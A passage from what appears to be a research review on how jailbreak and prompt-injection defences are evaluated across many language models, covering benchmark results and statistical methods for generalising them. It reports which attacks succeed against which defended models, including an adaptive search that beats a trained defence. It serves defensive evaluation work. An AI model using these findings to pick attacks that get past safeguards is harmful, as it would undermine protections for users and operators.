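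| Model | No defence | Paraphrase | Goal Priority | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10% | 5% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 11% | 3% | 3% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14% | 3% | 17% | 8% |
| Average of 49 models | 12% | 4% | 6% | 9% |

SmoothLLM lowered the average rate by about a quarter, but the rate rose on all three Gemini models in the matrix, from 10% to 15%, from 11% to 19% and from 14% to 19%. On the smallest Qwen3 model, it fell from 31% to 16%. A team that had tested SmoothLLM on every family except Gemini would have wrongly predicted that it would lower the rate on Gemini too.

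Within the Qwen2.5 family, Goal Priority's effect depended on model size. It lowered the rate from 6% to 1% at 72 billion parameters, from 11% to 6% at 32 billion, from 8% to 6% at 14 billion and from 17% to 15% at 7 billion. At 3 billion the rate went up. Goal Priority may work less well on smaller models because they are worse at following an instruction to weigh one goal against another, though Shen and colleagues did not test this. Paraphrase brought all seven Qwen2.5 models down to between 1% and 3%. The same helper does the rewording for every model, which may be why Paraphrase's effect varied so little within this family.

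The ranking of defences also depends on the attacks. An attack that searches at random for wording that works succeeded 35% of the time on average with no defence, 5% with Paraphrase and 28% with Goal Priority. Goal Priority did better than Paraphrase against an attack that rephrases the request, which succeeded 20% of the time with no defence, 15% with Paraphrase and 6% with Goal Priority. A different mix of the same 19 attacks could therefore have put Goal Priority ahead.

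Even 49 models are a convenience sample. Sixteen are Qwen models and nine descend from Llama, so two lineages make up just over half of every average. All 49 came out before June 2025. Eleven had undefended rates of 5% or less, so no defence could lower them by much. Shen and colleagues observe that defences bring larger gains on more vulnerable models, but this is partly arithmetic, since a rate of 30% can fall by more points than a rate of 3%.

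### Matrices with many empty cells

Benchmarks often test far fewer combinations of attacks, models and defences than their headline numbers imply. Shen and colleagues count 18 attacks and 33 models but no defences in HarmBench, an influential benchmark from 2024. A table of that kind shows how models differ in resistance to attacks, but not how well defences work. Later benchmarks added defences, but usually tested them on only a small share of the models listed.

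TeleAI-Safety, from China Telecom's AI institute, includes 14 models and 29 defences, or 406 possible pairs. Chen and colleagues attacked all 14 models, but their tables of attacks against defences cover only Vicuna-7B. Nobody can estimate from one model how a defence's effect varies between models, so the results can't indicate which defences would work on other models.

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, a platform for testing prompt injection, filled one row and one column of a table of models and defences. They compared eight defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and separately tested ten models with no added defence. On the undefended models, the success rate of a plain injection in a question-answering task ranged from 31% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 92% (GPT-4o). On the small model, a defence called PISanitizer cut the success rate in that task from 86% to 4%. Estimating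 that it would also bring GPT-4o down to about 4% assumes no interaction between model and defence, meaning that PISanitizer would reduce the success rate by the same proportion on both models. These results provide no evidence about whether that assumption holds.

Geng and colleagues also tested the defences with other models, but on other benchmarks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injections, cut the average success rate of plain injections on Qwen3-4B-Instruct only from 56% to 50%. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 42% to 6%. The two tests differ in model, tasks and attack, so any of these could explain the larger reduction.

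CASCADE covers 15 defences and carefully standardises the number of attempts, but it takes its two main measurements on different models. Luo and Han measured how much the defences reduced attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which they chose because attacks on them often succeed and tests are cheap. They measured usefulness on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. They then selected the best defences by weighing security on the first set of models against usefulness on the second.

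The paper then tests the three combinations it recommends on two newer models, using a new set of 200 harmful goals. The reductions in attack success largely persisted.

| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for security | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen for usefulness | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Chosen for low memory use | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

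This is direct evidence that a result can carry over to a later generation of models. It also fits the design of the combinations. Two consist entirely of separate filters and the third adds a protective prompt, so the protected model has little influence on whether they work. The evidence is still narrow, because both new models are small and the five attacks are the same as before. The table gives relative reductions, so an operator would need the undefended rates to know what risk remains. The combinations also blocked between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, none of which either model refused without the defences.

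INFUSE has the same imbalance between models and defences. Nguyen and colleagues attacked 19 undefended models and found success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%. A spending cap cut short the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate, so that figure is not a sign of resistance. The number of runs per model ranged from 94 to 1,977. They compared five defences on only five models, with 20 of the 56 attacks and at most 10 of the 40 tasks. They picked the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable, where the undefended success rate was 58.2%, compared with 19.6% for the whole benchmark. This choice makes differences between defences easier to see, but they warn against extending the size of the reductions to the full benchmark.

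One INFUSE result is a real example of the problem with defence X. Rewording the material that the agent reads lowered attack success by 16.3 points on average but raised it by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 on Qwen2.5-14B. If the average weights the five models equally, the rate on the other three must have fallen by about 30 points on average. For four of the five models, this defence ran on seven tasks, so each rate is based on at most 140 runs, and chance alone could move the difference between two such rates by about 12 points either way. The two rises may therefore be noise, but noise is much less likely to explain why the defence brought no improvement on two models and a drop of about 30 points on the others.

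Nguyen and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded in their own simple agent program and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model and task the same. Only 102 of 456 still worked. Some of those that failed would probably have failed on a second try in the original program too, since only successful attacks were replayed. Even so, a table row labelled with a model's name gives results for that model in only one agent program.

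A very small subset can establish even less. In the test by Niloy and Rahaman mentioned earlier, a protective prompt lowered the success rate by 40 points on each of two models. With only 20 prompts per model, the 95% interval for the difference between the two effects extends about 35 points in each direction. The equal reductions therefore don't establish that the prompt works equally well on both models, since the true reductions could be 55 points on one and 25 on the other.

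### Averages taken over different models

Empty cells also distort comparisons between defences, as the results of Hermon and colleagues show. They tested 15 models without defences and had four defences to compare, but not every defence was available for every model, so they had eight defended versions of three models.

| Model | No defence | ASIDE | ISE | SecAlign | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
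| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | not tested | not tested | 0.7% | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.2% | 7.5% | 19.3% | not tested | 3.1% |

The entries give the share of planted questions that the model answered as if they were instructions. SecAlign lowered this share by 50.0 points on average and DefensiveTokens by 38.2, but Hermon and colleagues note beside their table that these averages cover different sets of models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the only model tested with both defences, the reductions were about 48 and 47 points. Nearly all of the gap between the averages arises because SecAlign's second model was a Llama that started at 52.2%, while DefensiveTokens' second model was a Qwen that started at 32.2%. No defence could have lowered the Qwen model's share by more than 32.2 points, and DefensiveTokens lowered it by 29.1.

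A fair comparison of two defences uses only the models on which both were tested, which here leaves one or two models. The alternative is to estimate the missing entries from the rest of the table, which requires assumptions about how each defence's effect depends on the model.

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens have nearly identical attack success rates, but they differ in how the model handles the planted questions. Undefended, Llama 3.1 8B skipped 7.7% of them. It skipped 26.1% with SecAlign and 53.7% with DefensiveTokens. Of the questions that the undefended model had wrongly obeyed, it handled 54.0% properly as part of the document with SecAlign and 26.8% with DefensiveTokens. A table of attack success rates alone would not show this difference, though a translation company would find DefensiveTokens much worse.

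### Findings that recur

In none of these matrices with more than one model is a single defence best by every measure. Part of the reason is interaction, as with Goal Priority and Paraphrase on large and small models. Another part is that operators want different things. Hermon and colleagues express this as a rule for a system that must either keep or drop a suspicious passage. It should drop the passage when the probability of an attack exceeds

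C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec),

where C_fid is the cost of losing a harmless passage and C_sec is the cost of obeying a malicious one. If obeying costs nine times as much as losing, the system should drop anything with more than a 10% chance of being an attack. With the costs reversed, the threshold is 90%. Two operators with the same model and the same attackers can therefore be right to choose different defences.

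The loss of usefulness also varies by model, even when the filter works the same way each time. Luo and Han applied WildGuard, a widely used filter, to the output of three models. Llama 3's usefulness score fell from 73.3 to 72.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 79.7 to 71.8. In INFUSE, explicit warnings against injected instructions reduced average attack success the most, from 58.2% to 14.3%. They raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points on Gemma 3 12B.

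Rankings of defences often differ from one matrix to another. Paraphrase had the lowest average attack success of the nine defences in PandaGuard, while Chen and colleagues found that paraphrasing did little for Vicuna-7B. They rated ICD, which adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt, among the best defences on that model. Luo and Han, averaging over a Vicuna model and GPT-3.5, found that ICD cut attack success by only 12.1%. The choice of model probably does not explain all of that disagreement, because both tests included a Vicuna model. The attacks, judges and settings also differed, so the defence effect δ(d), which the formula treats as a property of the defence, partly reflects how each team ran its tests.

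Some defences helped, or at least did no harm, on every model tested. In PandaGuard, four of the nine defences never raised the rounded attack success rate on any of the 49 models: Paraphrase, a version of SmoothLLM that rewords the request, a check in which a model reviews the answer, and a protective prompt called Self-Reminder. But a defence can avoid raising the rate without lowering it on every model. Self-Reminder cut it from 10% to 1% on Llama-3.1-405B but left it at 14% on Qwen2.5-3B. In INFUSE, markers around untrusted material lowered attack success on all five models, by 32.5 points on average.

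Hermon and colleagues tested four defences on two models each. Every defence lowered the share of planted questions obeyed on both of its models, and raised the share skipped. With SecAlign, both Llama models obeyed fewer than 1% of these questions, which were fixed in advance, whereas the adaptive search described earlier succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign 70B.

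## From the models tested to a wider population of models

In PandaGuard, the Paraphrase defence did not raise the attack success rate on any of 49 models. To extend that result to a fiftieth model, a researcher has to treat the 49 as a sample from a larger population and ask how different the result might have been with other models, which running more attacks on the same 49 doesn't show.

### Fixed and random effects

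Experimental psychologists had the same problem with words. Herbert Clark named it in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), a critique of how psychologists analysed experiments on language. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two possible titles for one imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The data are the same, but only the second title covers untested words, so it needs an analysis that accounts for the choice of words.

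A factor in an experiment is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the cases tested, and random if those cases stand in for a larger population. Researchers had long treated the people in their experiments as random and the words as fixed. The models in a table of defences can be either. An operator who runs three models and has results for all three can treat them as fixed, but someone making a claim about "any LLM" has to treat the tested models as random.

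Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, the mistake could make false positives at least ten times as common as intended. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several imaging datasets and found that in most of them the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, the correct analysis shrank the standardised effect by 17% when 16 people saw 64 stimuli, and by 67% when 64 people saw 16 stimuli. Adding people made the problem worse, because it gave a more precise answer about the same few stimuli. A typical paper on a defence has a similar imbalance, with hundreds of attacks corresponding to the people and a handful of models corresponding to the stimuli.

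Researchers have to choose the population before they calculate anything. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) borrows a rule from guidelines for clinical trials that researchers should first write down the quantity they want to estimate, including the measure, the population it covers, how to collect the data and how to summarise them. If a paper never names its population of models, readers have to guess what its measurements estimate.

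### Eight models and a ninth

Suppose a team tests a defence on eight models, with 500 independent attack attempts on each model with the defence and 500 without. The defence lowers the attack success rate by 40, 38, 35, 33, 30, 28, 12 and −4 percentage points, where −4 means that the last model became slightly easier to attack. The mean reduction is 26.5 points and the standard deviation, s, is about 15.0.

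The team can now answer three different questions.

| Question | 95% interval for the reduction, in points |
|---|---|
| What is the average for these eight models? | 24 to 29 |
| What is the average for the population they come from? | 14 to 39 |
| What will the reduction be on a ninth model? | −11 to 64 |

The first interval treats the models as fixed, so the only uncertainty is the luck of individual attempts. (It is the widest that 500 attempts allow, with success rates near 50%.) The second treats them as random and is the usual confidence interval for a mean:

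26.5 ± t × s / √8,

where t is 2.365 for eight observations. The third is a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the result for one new model:

26.5 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/8).

The added 1 under the root represents how far the new model may differ from the average, and it doesn't shrink as the team tests more models. With thousands of models and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would narrow towards 26.5, but the prediction interval would still run from about −3 to 56. So a team can be almost certain that a defence helps on average and still be less sure that it will help on the next model. Under this calculation, with eight models tested, the chance that the defence makes the ninth easier to attack is about 7%.

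The last two rows rest on assumptions that the data barely support. They assume that the eight models tested and the ninth are independent draws from the same population, and that the effects are roughly normally distributed. The effects don't look normal, since six lie between 28 and 40 and the other two are lower. The upper limit of 64 points isn't believable for a defence whose effect never exceeded 40, and it is impossible for any model whose undefended rate is below 64%.

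A cruder method does not assume a normal distribution, but it still assumes that the ninth model is another draw from the same population as the first eight. If so, the ninth is as likely as any of the others to be the worst of the nine, so it has a one in nine (11%) chance of doing worse than −4. By the same reasoning, it has a 78% chance of falling between −4 and 40. The team would need 39 models to get a 95% interval this way.

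### Where the spread comes from

The variance of the eight effects (the square of their standard deviation) is about 226. Its two parts, called variance components, come from real differences between models and from chance in each measurement. With 500 attempts per cell, chance contributes at most 10, leaving at least 216 for real differences. With 20 attempts per cell, as in the test by Niloy and Rahaman, chance alone could contribute 250, so eight results with the same spread couldn't show that the models differed.

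Once a team has 500 attempts per cell, even infinitely many more would narrow the interval of 14 to 39 by only about 2%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured a similar limit on a test of programming skill, running 16 models five times on each of 99 problems. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval for the median model's score by only 14%, because about 80% of the problems came out the same way in all five runs. They also show that treating each model's 495 runs as independent produces an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide for a claim about those 99 problems.

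Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variance among several sources at once. For a defence tested on n models with a attacks each, treating both as random samples,

variance of the average effect = σ²(model) / n + σ²(attack) / a + σ²(rest) / (n × a).

The last term contains the noise and whatever is specific to one pairing of model and attack. PandaGuard has 49 models and 19 attacks, which give 931 results for each defence, but only this last term is divided by 931. If the effect varied as much between attacks as between models, the 19 attacks would contribute about two and a half times as much variance to the average as the 49 models.

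Evaluators of AI systems have begun to use these methods, mostly to generalise over test questions. *New Report* (2026) summarises guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on statistical models for AI evaluation. It separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. In data from 22 models, some pairs of models differed significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The report also compares the variance on two tasks where a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models' results varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from question to question, than on a task that asks whether an argument is valid. Two defences with the same average effect could likewise differ in how much their effects vary between models, and an operator with a new model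 would prefer the one that varies less. To find out which one that is, an analyst has to treat the models as random, whereas NIST's analysis generalises over questions.

*HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), treats each model's score as coming from a common distribution, whose centre and spread the analyst estimates along with the scores. Each estimate also uses the other models' results, so a model with few results is pulled towards the average and a model with many hardly moves. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It also stops the largest group from dominating the overall estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two subject scores.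 An analyst could use the same structure on PandaGuard, with model families in place of subjects, so that the sixteen Qwen models don't dominate the result.

The method is Bayesian, so the analyst has to state in advance how much models are likely to differ. When Luettgau and colleagues compare Claude with GPT-4o, they start by assuming a probability of about 95% that the spread between models is less than 5 points, for scores near 50%. This assumption does little harm when the aim is to compare those two models using thousands of answers, but it would seriously distort a prediction of how a ninth model responds to a defence. Results from two or three models can hardly correct an assumption about the spread, so the prediction interval would be narrow mainly because the analyst had assumed a small spread. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what such assumptions imply before fitting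 anything, and for defences this check matters more than the choice of software.

The largest study of variance components in this field covers ability rather than safety. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The identity of a model's submitter explained about 9% of the variance relevant to its rank, more than either its architecture or its type of fine-tuning. They warn that the submitter is a proxy for many things, including undocumented differences in training. If the same holds for defences, a team that picks models to cover several architectures may miss the differences that most affect how well a defence works.

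Hardy and colleagues also ask whether scores rise with model size at the same pace in every context. They divide the squared average effect by the sum of itself and the variance of the effect across contexts, so a value of 1 would mean the same trend in every context. Their result was 0.53, which means the variation was nearly as large as the trend. The same calculation gives 0.76 for the invented defence, which seems high, but that defence still has a 7% chance of doing harm on the next model.

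### Models with shared ancestors

Many entries on the leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. The leaderboard has thousands of entries, but they contain much less information than thousands of separate observations would. Published tables of defences have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The correction is the one used earlier for prompts written from a single template. If n models fall into families of k, and results within a family have correlation r, the table is worth about

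n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent models. With 49 models in seven families of seven and a correlation of 0.6, that is 49 / 4.6, or about 11. Any confidence interval computed as if there were 49 independent models is too narrow by a factor of about 2.1.

Adding models from families already tested hardly raises the effective number of independent models. Seven more, one from each existing family, would raise it from 10.7 to 10.8. Seven models from seven new families would raise it to nearly 18, provided the analyst gave each family a suitable weight. PandaGuard's real families differ in size, which lowers the effective number. If the correlation within them were also 0.6, its sixteen Qwen models would count as about 1.6 independent models, and so would its nine descendants of Llama.

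The value 0.6 is invented, and the true correlation must differ from one defence to another. Within the Qwen2.5 family, for instance, Paraphrase gave similar results on every model, while Goal Priority's results varied. A team therefore has to estimate r separately for each defence, using several models from each of several families.

The correlation is also the share of the real variance that lies between families, which makes it useful for prediction. Suppose the total variance is 225 (a standard deviation of 15 points), with 135 between families and 90 within them, so that r = 0.6. The 95% prediction interval is then about 20 points either way for a new member of a family with seven tested models, and about 31 points either way for a model from an untested family, assuming the team knows the variances exactly. This is the statistical difference between the third and fourth claims on the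 ladder at the start. The interval is narrower for a model from a tested family, but it is still wide.

Models from different developers may be related too. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 leading models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another much more than with expert human raters, and the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error when the ratings were compared with how much pupils learned. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share mistakes because they share much of their training data. Rating lessons is very different from resisting attacks, so this is only weak evidence about defences. But it points to a limit of variance components. A feature that every tested model shares adds nothing to the spread between them, so no variance component can reveal it, even if the defence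 depends on it entirely.

### When every tested model passes

Often the team has no failures to analyse, because the defence met the standard on every model tested. The bound derived earlier for clean runs of prompts works for models as well. If the defence passes on n independent models, the share of the population on which it would fail is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent models, all passing | Share of the population that could still fail |
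|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The security tests of DataFilter covered two protected models. Even if both had passed a demanding standard, the filter could still fail on most other models. This doesn't make failure likely, but anyone who expects success is relying on something other than the number of models tested, such as an understanding of how the filter works.

Shared ancestry weakens the bound further. Four of the nine defences in PandaGuard did not raise the rate on any model. If the 49 models were independent, the upper bound on the share of models on which such a defence does harm would be about 6%. If they are equivalent to only 11 independent models, the bound is about 24%. The bound also assumes that the defence was chosen before the results were known. Looking through nine defences and picking those with clean records makes it more likely that a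 clean record is due to luck.

The bound takes each pass as correct, too.

### Would a second study agree?

An operator may want to know whether the same defence would perform best if another team repeated the study with other models. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, express this as a probability. They define a study's external validity as the chance that two teams would get results differing by no more than a tolerance ε if each ran the same tests on n models drawn at random from the same population.

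How much two sets of results differ depends on what the reader wants to know. A kernel is a mathematical function that scores how alike two results are, based only on what matters to that question. Matteucci and Neumann offer one kernel for whether a given competitor keeps its rank, one for whether the top few stay the same, and one for whether the whole ranking holds. A distance called the maximum mean discrepancy then uses the kernel's scores to compare all the results of one study with all those of the other.

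The simplest question is which defence is best. The kernel is then 1 if two models have the same best defence and 0 if they don't, and the discrepancy is the Euclidean distance between the two teams' lists of the share of models on which each defence is best. If one team finds X best on 70% of its models and Y on 30%, and the other finds each best on 50%, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28.

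Matteucci and Neumann prove that a study is large enough, for a required chance α of agreement, once

n ≥ 2 × (1 − k̄) / ((1 − α) × ε²),

where k̄ is the average similarity between two models drawn at random. Suppose that X is best on 70% of the population, Y on 20% and Z on 10%. Two random models then agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). For a 90% chance that two studies differ by no more than 0.28, the formula asks for about 115 models each. That is a cautious guarantee and far fewer would probably do, so they also describe how to run a study in stages, re-estimating the required size from the results so far.

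They require every defence to be tested on every model, and the models to be drawn at random. Most of the tables described earlier don't meet the first condition unless the missing results are estimated. A high score also means only that two studies of the same population of models would agree, and both could be wrong about a model from outside it.

### Classes with no chance of selection

*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, describes the stimuli in an experiment as a random sample of those the researchers could have presented. Researchers rarely choose AI models at random, because access and cost limit which ones they can test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own study. They used all the programming problems from the most recent period available, rather than a random sample from a population, and they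 describe generalising their results beyond those problems as an idealisation.

If a sample is unrepresentative but contains a few models of each kind, reweighting may correct it. Reweighting cannot correct for a class of models that had no chance of selection. Suppose that 20% of the models an operator will use next year belong to such a class, and that a defence has passed on 59 independent models from the other 80%. The team can put an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate among that 80%. The failure rate in the untested class could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the upper limit for all the operator's models is 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%. Testing another thousand models of the old kinds would lower this limit only to about 20%. For a single model known to belong to the untested class, the limit is 100%.

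A confidence interval describes how results would vary if the same sampling procedure were repeated. If that procedure can never select a certain class of models, the results don't depend on how that class behaves. A wider interval wouldn't fix this, because the data don't show how much wider to make it. Matteucci and Neumann similarly point out that when a setting has an unlimited range, the experimenter may have to restrict it, and the claim then covers only the restricted part.

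Future models could not have been selected for testing. People who extend a result to next month's release assume that the new model will resemble past releases in the ways that matter to the defence. That assumption may well be reasonable for a small update and doubtful for a model that takes in sound or runs other programs, but it needs its own argument in either case.

### Transportability

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out what such an argument must contain in *External Validity* (2014). They call a result transportable if someone can work out the effect in a new population from experiments in an old one and observations of the new one. The analyst draws a diagram of causes, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences, and marks every place where the two populations might differ. By leaving a place unmarked, the analyst claims that the mechanism there is the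 same in both.

If none of the marked differences can affect the outcome once the defence is in place, the old result carries over unchanged. If some can, the analyst looks for measured features z, not themselves altered by the defence, that account for all of their influence. Among models with the same z, it then no longer matters which population a model comes from, and the result for the new population is

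P*(outcome | defence installed) = Σ P(outcome | defence installed, z) × P*(z),

where the sum runs over the values of z and the star marks the new population. In words, take the result for each kind of model and reweight by how common that kind is in the new population.

Suppose a protective prompt lowers attack success by 35 points on models that follow instructions well and by 5 points on those that follow them badly, and that nothing else about a model affects the reduction. In a test where 80% of the models follow instructions well, the average reduction is 29 points. If only 30% of an operator's models do, the operator should expect a reduction of 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 5, or 14 points. This formula can't give an estimate for new models whose level of instruction-following nobody has tested.

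The diagram is most useful when the new class of model differs from the tested models in ways that don't affect the result. For example, an input filter limits how many attacks from a static set can succeed, and the same limit applies to an untested class because no arrow runs from the model to the filter's decisions. An adaptive attacker adds an arrow from the model to the attacks, which in turn affect the filter's decisions, so the limit may not hold for the new class.

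This method's conclusion is only as reliable as the decision to leave certain arrows out of the diagram. Results from the old class of models, however many, cannot show that an untested difference is harmless. The evidence has to come from knowledge of how the defence works, or from experiments that change one feature of a model at a time. An engineer can defend most of the diagram for a filter separate from the model by pointing to the code, but nobody can yet draw the diagram for safety training with much confidence.

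### Whether the effect keeps its sign

In *Elements of External Validity* (2023), written for political scientists, Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman separate the question of how large an effect will be elsewhere from the less demanding question of whether it will have the same sign. To answer the second, they advise researchers to vary the conditions deliberately and test whether the effect has the same sign in each. For a defence, that means choosing models that differ as much as possible in whatever the defence might depend on, rather than a random sample, which would consist mostly of ordinary models.

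For each model, the team calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a reduction at least as large as the observed one if the defence did nothing or made things worse. To claim that the defence helps on at least r of the K models tested, the team multiplies the r-th smallest p-value by K − r + 1 and checks that the product is below 0.05. The multiplication corrects for having looked at several models.

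For the eight invented models, with 500 attempts per cell, the reduction of 12 points has a p-value of about 0.00007, and the reduction of −4 points has a p-value of about 0.9. Since 2 × 0.00007 is far below 0.05, the team can say that the defence helps on at least seven of the eight models, but the p-value of 0.9 means it can't say that for all eight. The average reduction of 26.5 points does not show this. A sensible team would next ask what sets the last two models apart. A plausible answer would be a candidate for z in the transport formula.

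Concluding that the effect has the same sign in an untested model requires a further assumption, roughly that the effect there lies within the range of effects in the tested cases. This is a weaker assumption than random sampling, and it is more believable if the team deliberately varied the cases. It still fails for a class of models that differs in some way the team didn't think to vary.

A defence can lower the rate of successful attacks on a model without bringing it below a required threshold. A team with such a threshold can still choose deliberately varied models, but test whether each model's attack success rate with the defence is below the threshold. It can claim that all the chosen models meet the standard only if every p-value is below 0.05. With a threshold of 10% and 500 independent attempts per model, this means that no more than 38 attacks can succeed against any model.

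## Predicting the result for a model not yet tested

The prediction interval for a ninth model uses no information about that model except that it comes from the same population as the other eight. An operator usually knows more, such as who made the model and roughly how capable it is, and can also ask it some questions. If models that give similar answers also resist attacks similarly well, a short test of the new model, combined with long tests of older ones, may predict how the new model would do in a long test.

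### Placing a model by its answers

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) build a map of models from their answers. Their method needs no access to a model's weights and has five steps.

1. Put the same m questions to every model, including the new one.
2. Turn each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, with an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
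3. Measure how far apart each pair of models is. If v(i, q) is the vector for model i's answer to question q, the distance between models i and k is √[(1/m) × Σ ‖v(i, q) − v(k, q)‖²], where the sum runs over the questions.
4. Give each model a position in a space of a few dimensions (usually eight), so that the distances between positions match the measured distances as closely as possible.
5. Predict the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models around it. In one version, the prediction is the average of the five nearest, so neighbours at 49%, 55%, 58%, 62% and 66% would give 58%.

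Helm and colleagues collected answers from 82 models from 24 providers to 2,622 prompts, 254 of them harmless controls. A keyword judge counted an answer as a success if it had at least ten characters and none of 30 stock refusal phrases, and GPT-4o-mini judged a smaller sample by content. The two judges ranked the models similarly, but the average success rate was 51% according to the keyword judge and 23% according to GPT-4o-mini. Any predicted success rate is therefore specific to one judge.

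Helm and colleagues excluded three models with incomplete answers, leaving 79 for the prediction test. They split these at random into 50 models with known rates and 29 to predict, and repeated this 200 times. With only five questions per new model, they took a weighted combination of the map's prediction and the model's own success rate on those questions. Under both judges, this predicted the new models' rates more accurately than the average rate of other models from the same provider did.

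They also tried to pick out the most susceptible quarter of models. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.25 for guessing. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten questions and 0.94 with fifty, which is about 98% fewer questions than the full test uses.

However, the map contributes little to the 0.94. The combination gave the new model's own results an average weight of 17% with one question and 84% with fifty. Compared with counting successes on the same questions, it reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five questions and by 0.3 points with fifty. An operator who can run fifty prompts on the new model therefore learns most of what this method offers from those results alone, and the older models help mainly when the operator can ask only a handful of questions.

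Harmless questions placed the models on the map about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a developer could get a first estimate without sending any harmful requests. Helm and colleagues think this suggests that the map captures how a model generally answers. If so, estimates from the map could be wrong when a developer changes a model's resistance to attack without much changing how it generally answers, or the reverse.

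The method also worked on 100 versions of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that differed only in their system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The success rate of attacks on these versions ranged from 22% to 80%.

### Borrowing a neighbour's defence

Helm and colleagues then used the map to choose a defence for each model. Each defence was one of 220 examples of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's message. For each of 23 development models, they found the example that most reduced attack success on 99 attacks. They then tested these examples on other models with 550 attacks.

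For 30 of these other models, they could compare borrowing an example from the nearest development model on the map with borrowing one from a development model by the same provider. Under the keyword judge, the nearest model's example lowered attack success by 32.7 points and the same provider's by 28.6. The nearest model's example did better on 14 of the 30 models, did worse on 8 and tied on 8. Under the other judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points.

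The gain also depends on how many dimensions the map has. Helm and colleagues chose this number for each model by cross-validation, using results on the other models. With eight dimensions, their default for predicting attack success, the gains would have been 2.0 and 0.7 points, and either could plausibly be due to chance.

A borrowed defence helped less when the two models were further apart. Helm and colleagues sorted the pairs of models into ten groups by distance, using the full distances from step 3. The rank correlations between distance and benefit were −0.88 and −0.82 under the two judges, where −1 would be a perfect decline. On the two-dimensional map that cross-validation chose for matching under the keyword judge, the correlation was −0.44, which could be due to chance. Part of the decline could also be arithmetic, if the more distant models had lower undefended rates.

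Helm and colleagues chose representative models for developing defences using k-medoids, a method that picks k real models to minimise the total distance from every model to its nearest pick. On the 15 models that had received every development model's defence, three picks gave 93% of the benefit of all 23 development models under one judge and 99% under the other. The 82 models also fell into three loose groups, of 67, 12 and 3.

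One good example may explain much of this. Giving the best example to all 15 models lowered attack success by 28.2 points under the keyword judge, while matching each model to its nearest neighbour lowered it by 27.6. Under the other judge, both lowered it by 15.0 points. Nobody could have known beforehand which example would do best. Still, the result suggests that finding a good example matters more than matching it to the model, and Helm and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

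Three models that are enough for developing this defence might be a poor choice for testing a defence. K-medoids tends to select typical models, because they are close to many others, whereas the deliberately varied test described earlier would include models far from the rest.

The borrowed defence also made models less useful. When Helm and colleagues gave development models their own best examples, the share of harmless requests they answered fell from 0.73 to 0.41 under the keyword judge and from 0.68 to 0.47 under the other judge. On attacks not used to choose the examples, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones. The defence seems mostly to have made models refuse more requests of every kind.

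Helm and colleagues transferred only this kind of defence and tested it with a static attack set. A separate filter might work equally well at any distance on this map, and the benefit of safety training might depend on features the map doesn't record.

### Item response theory

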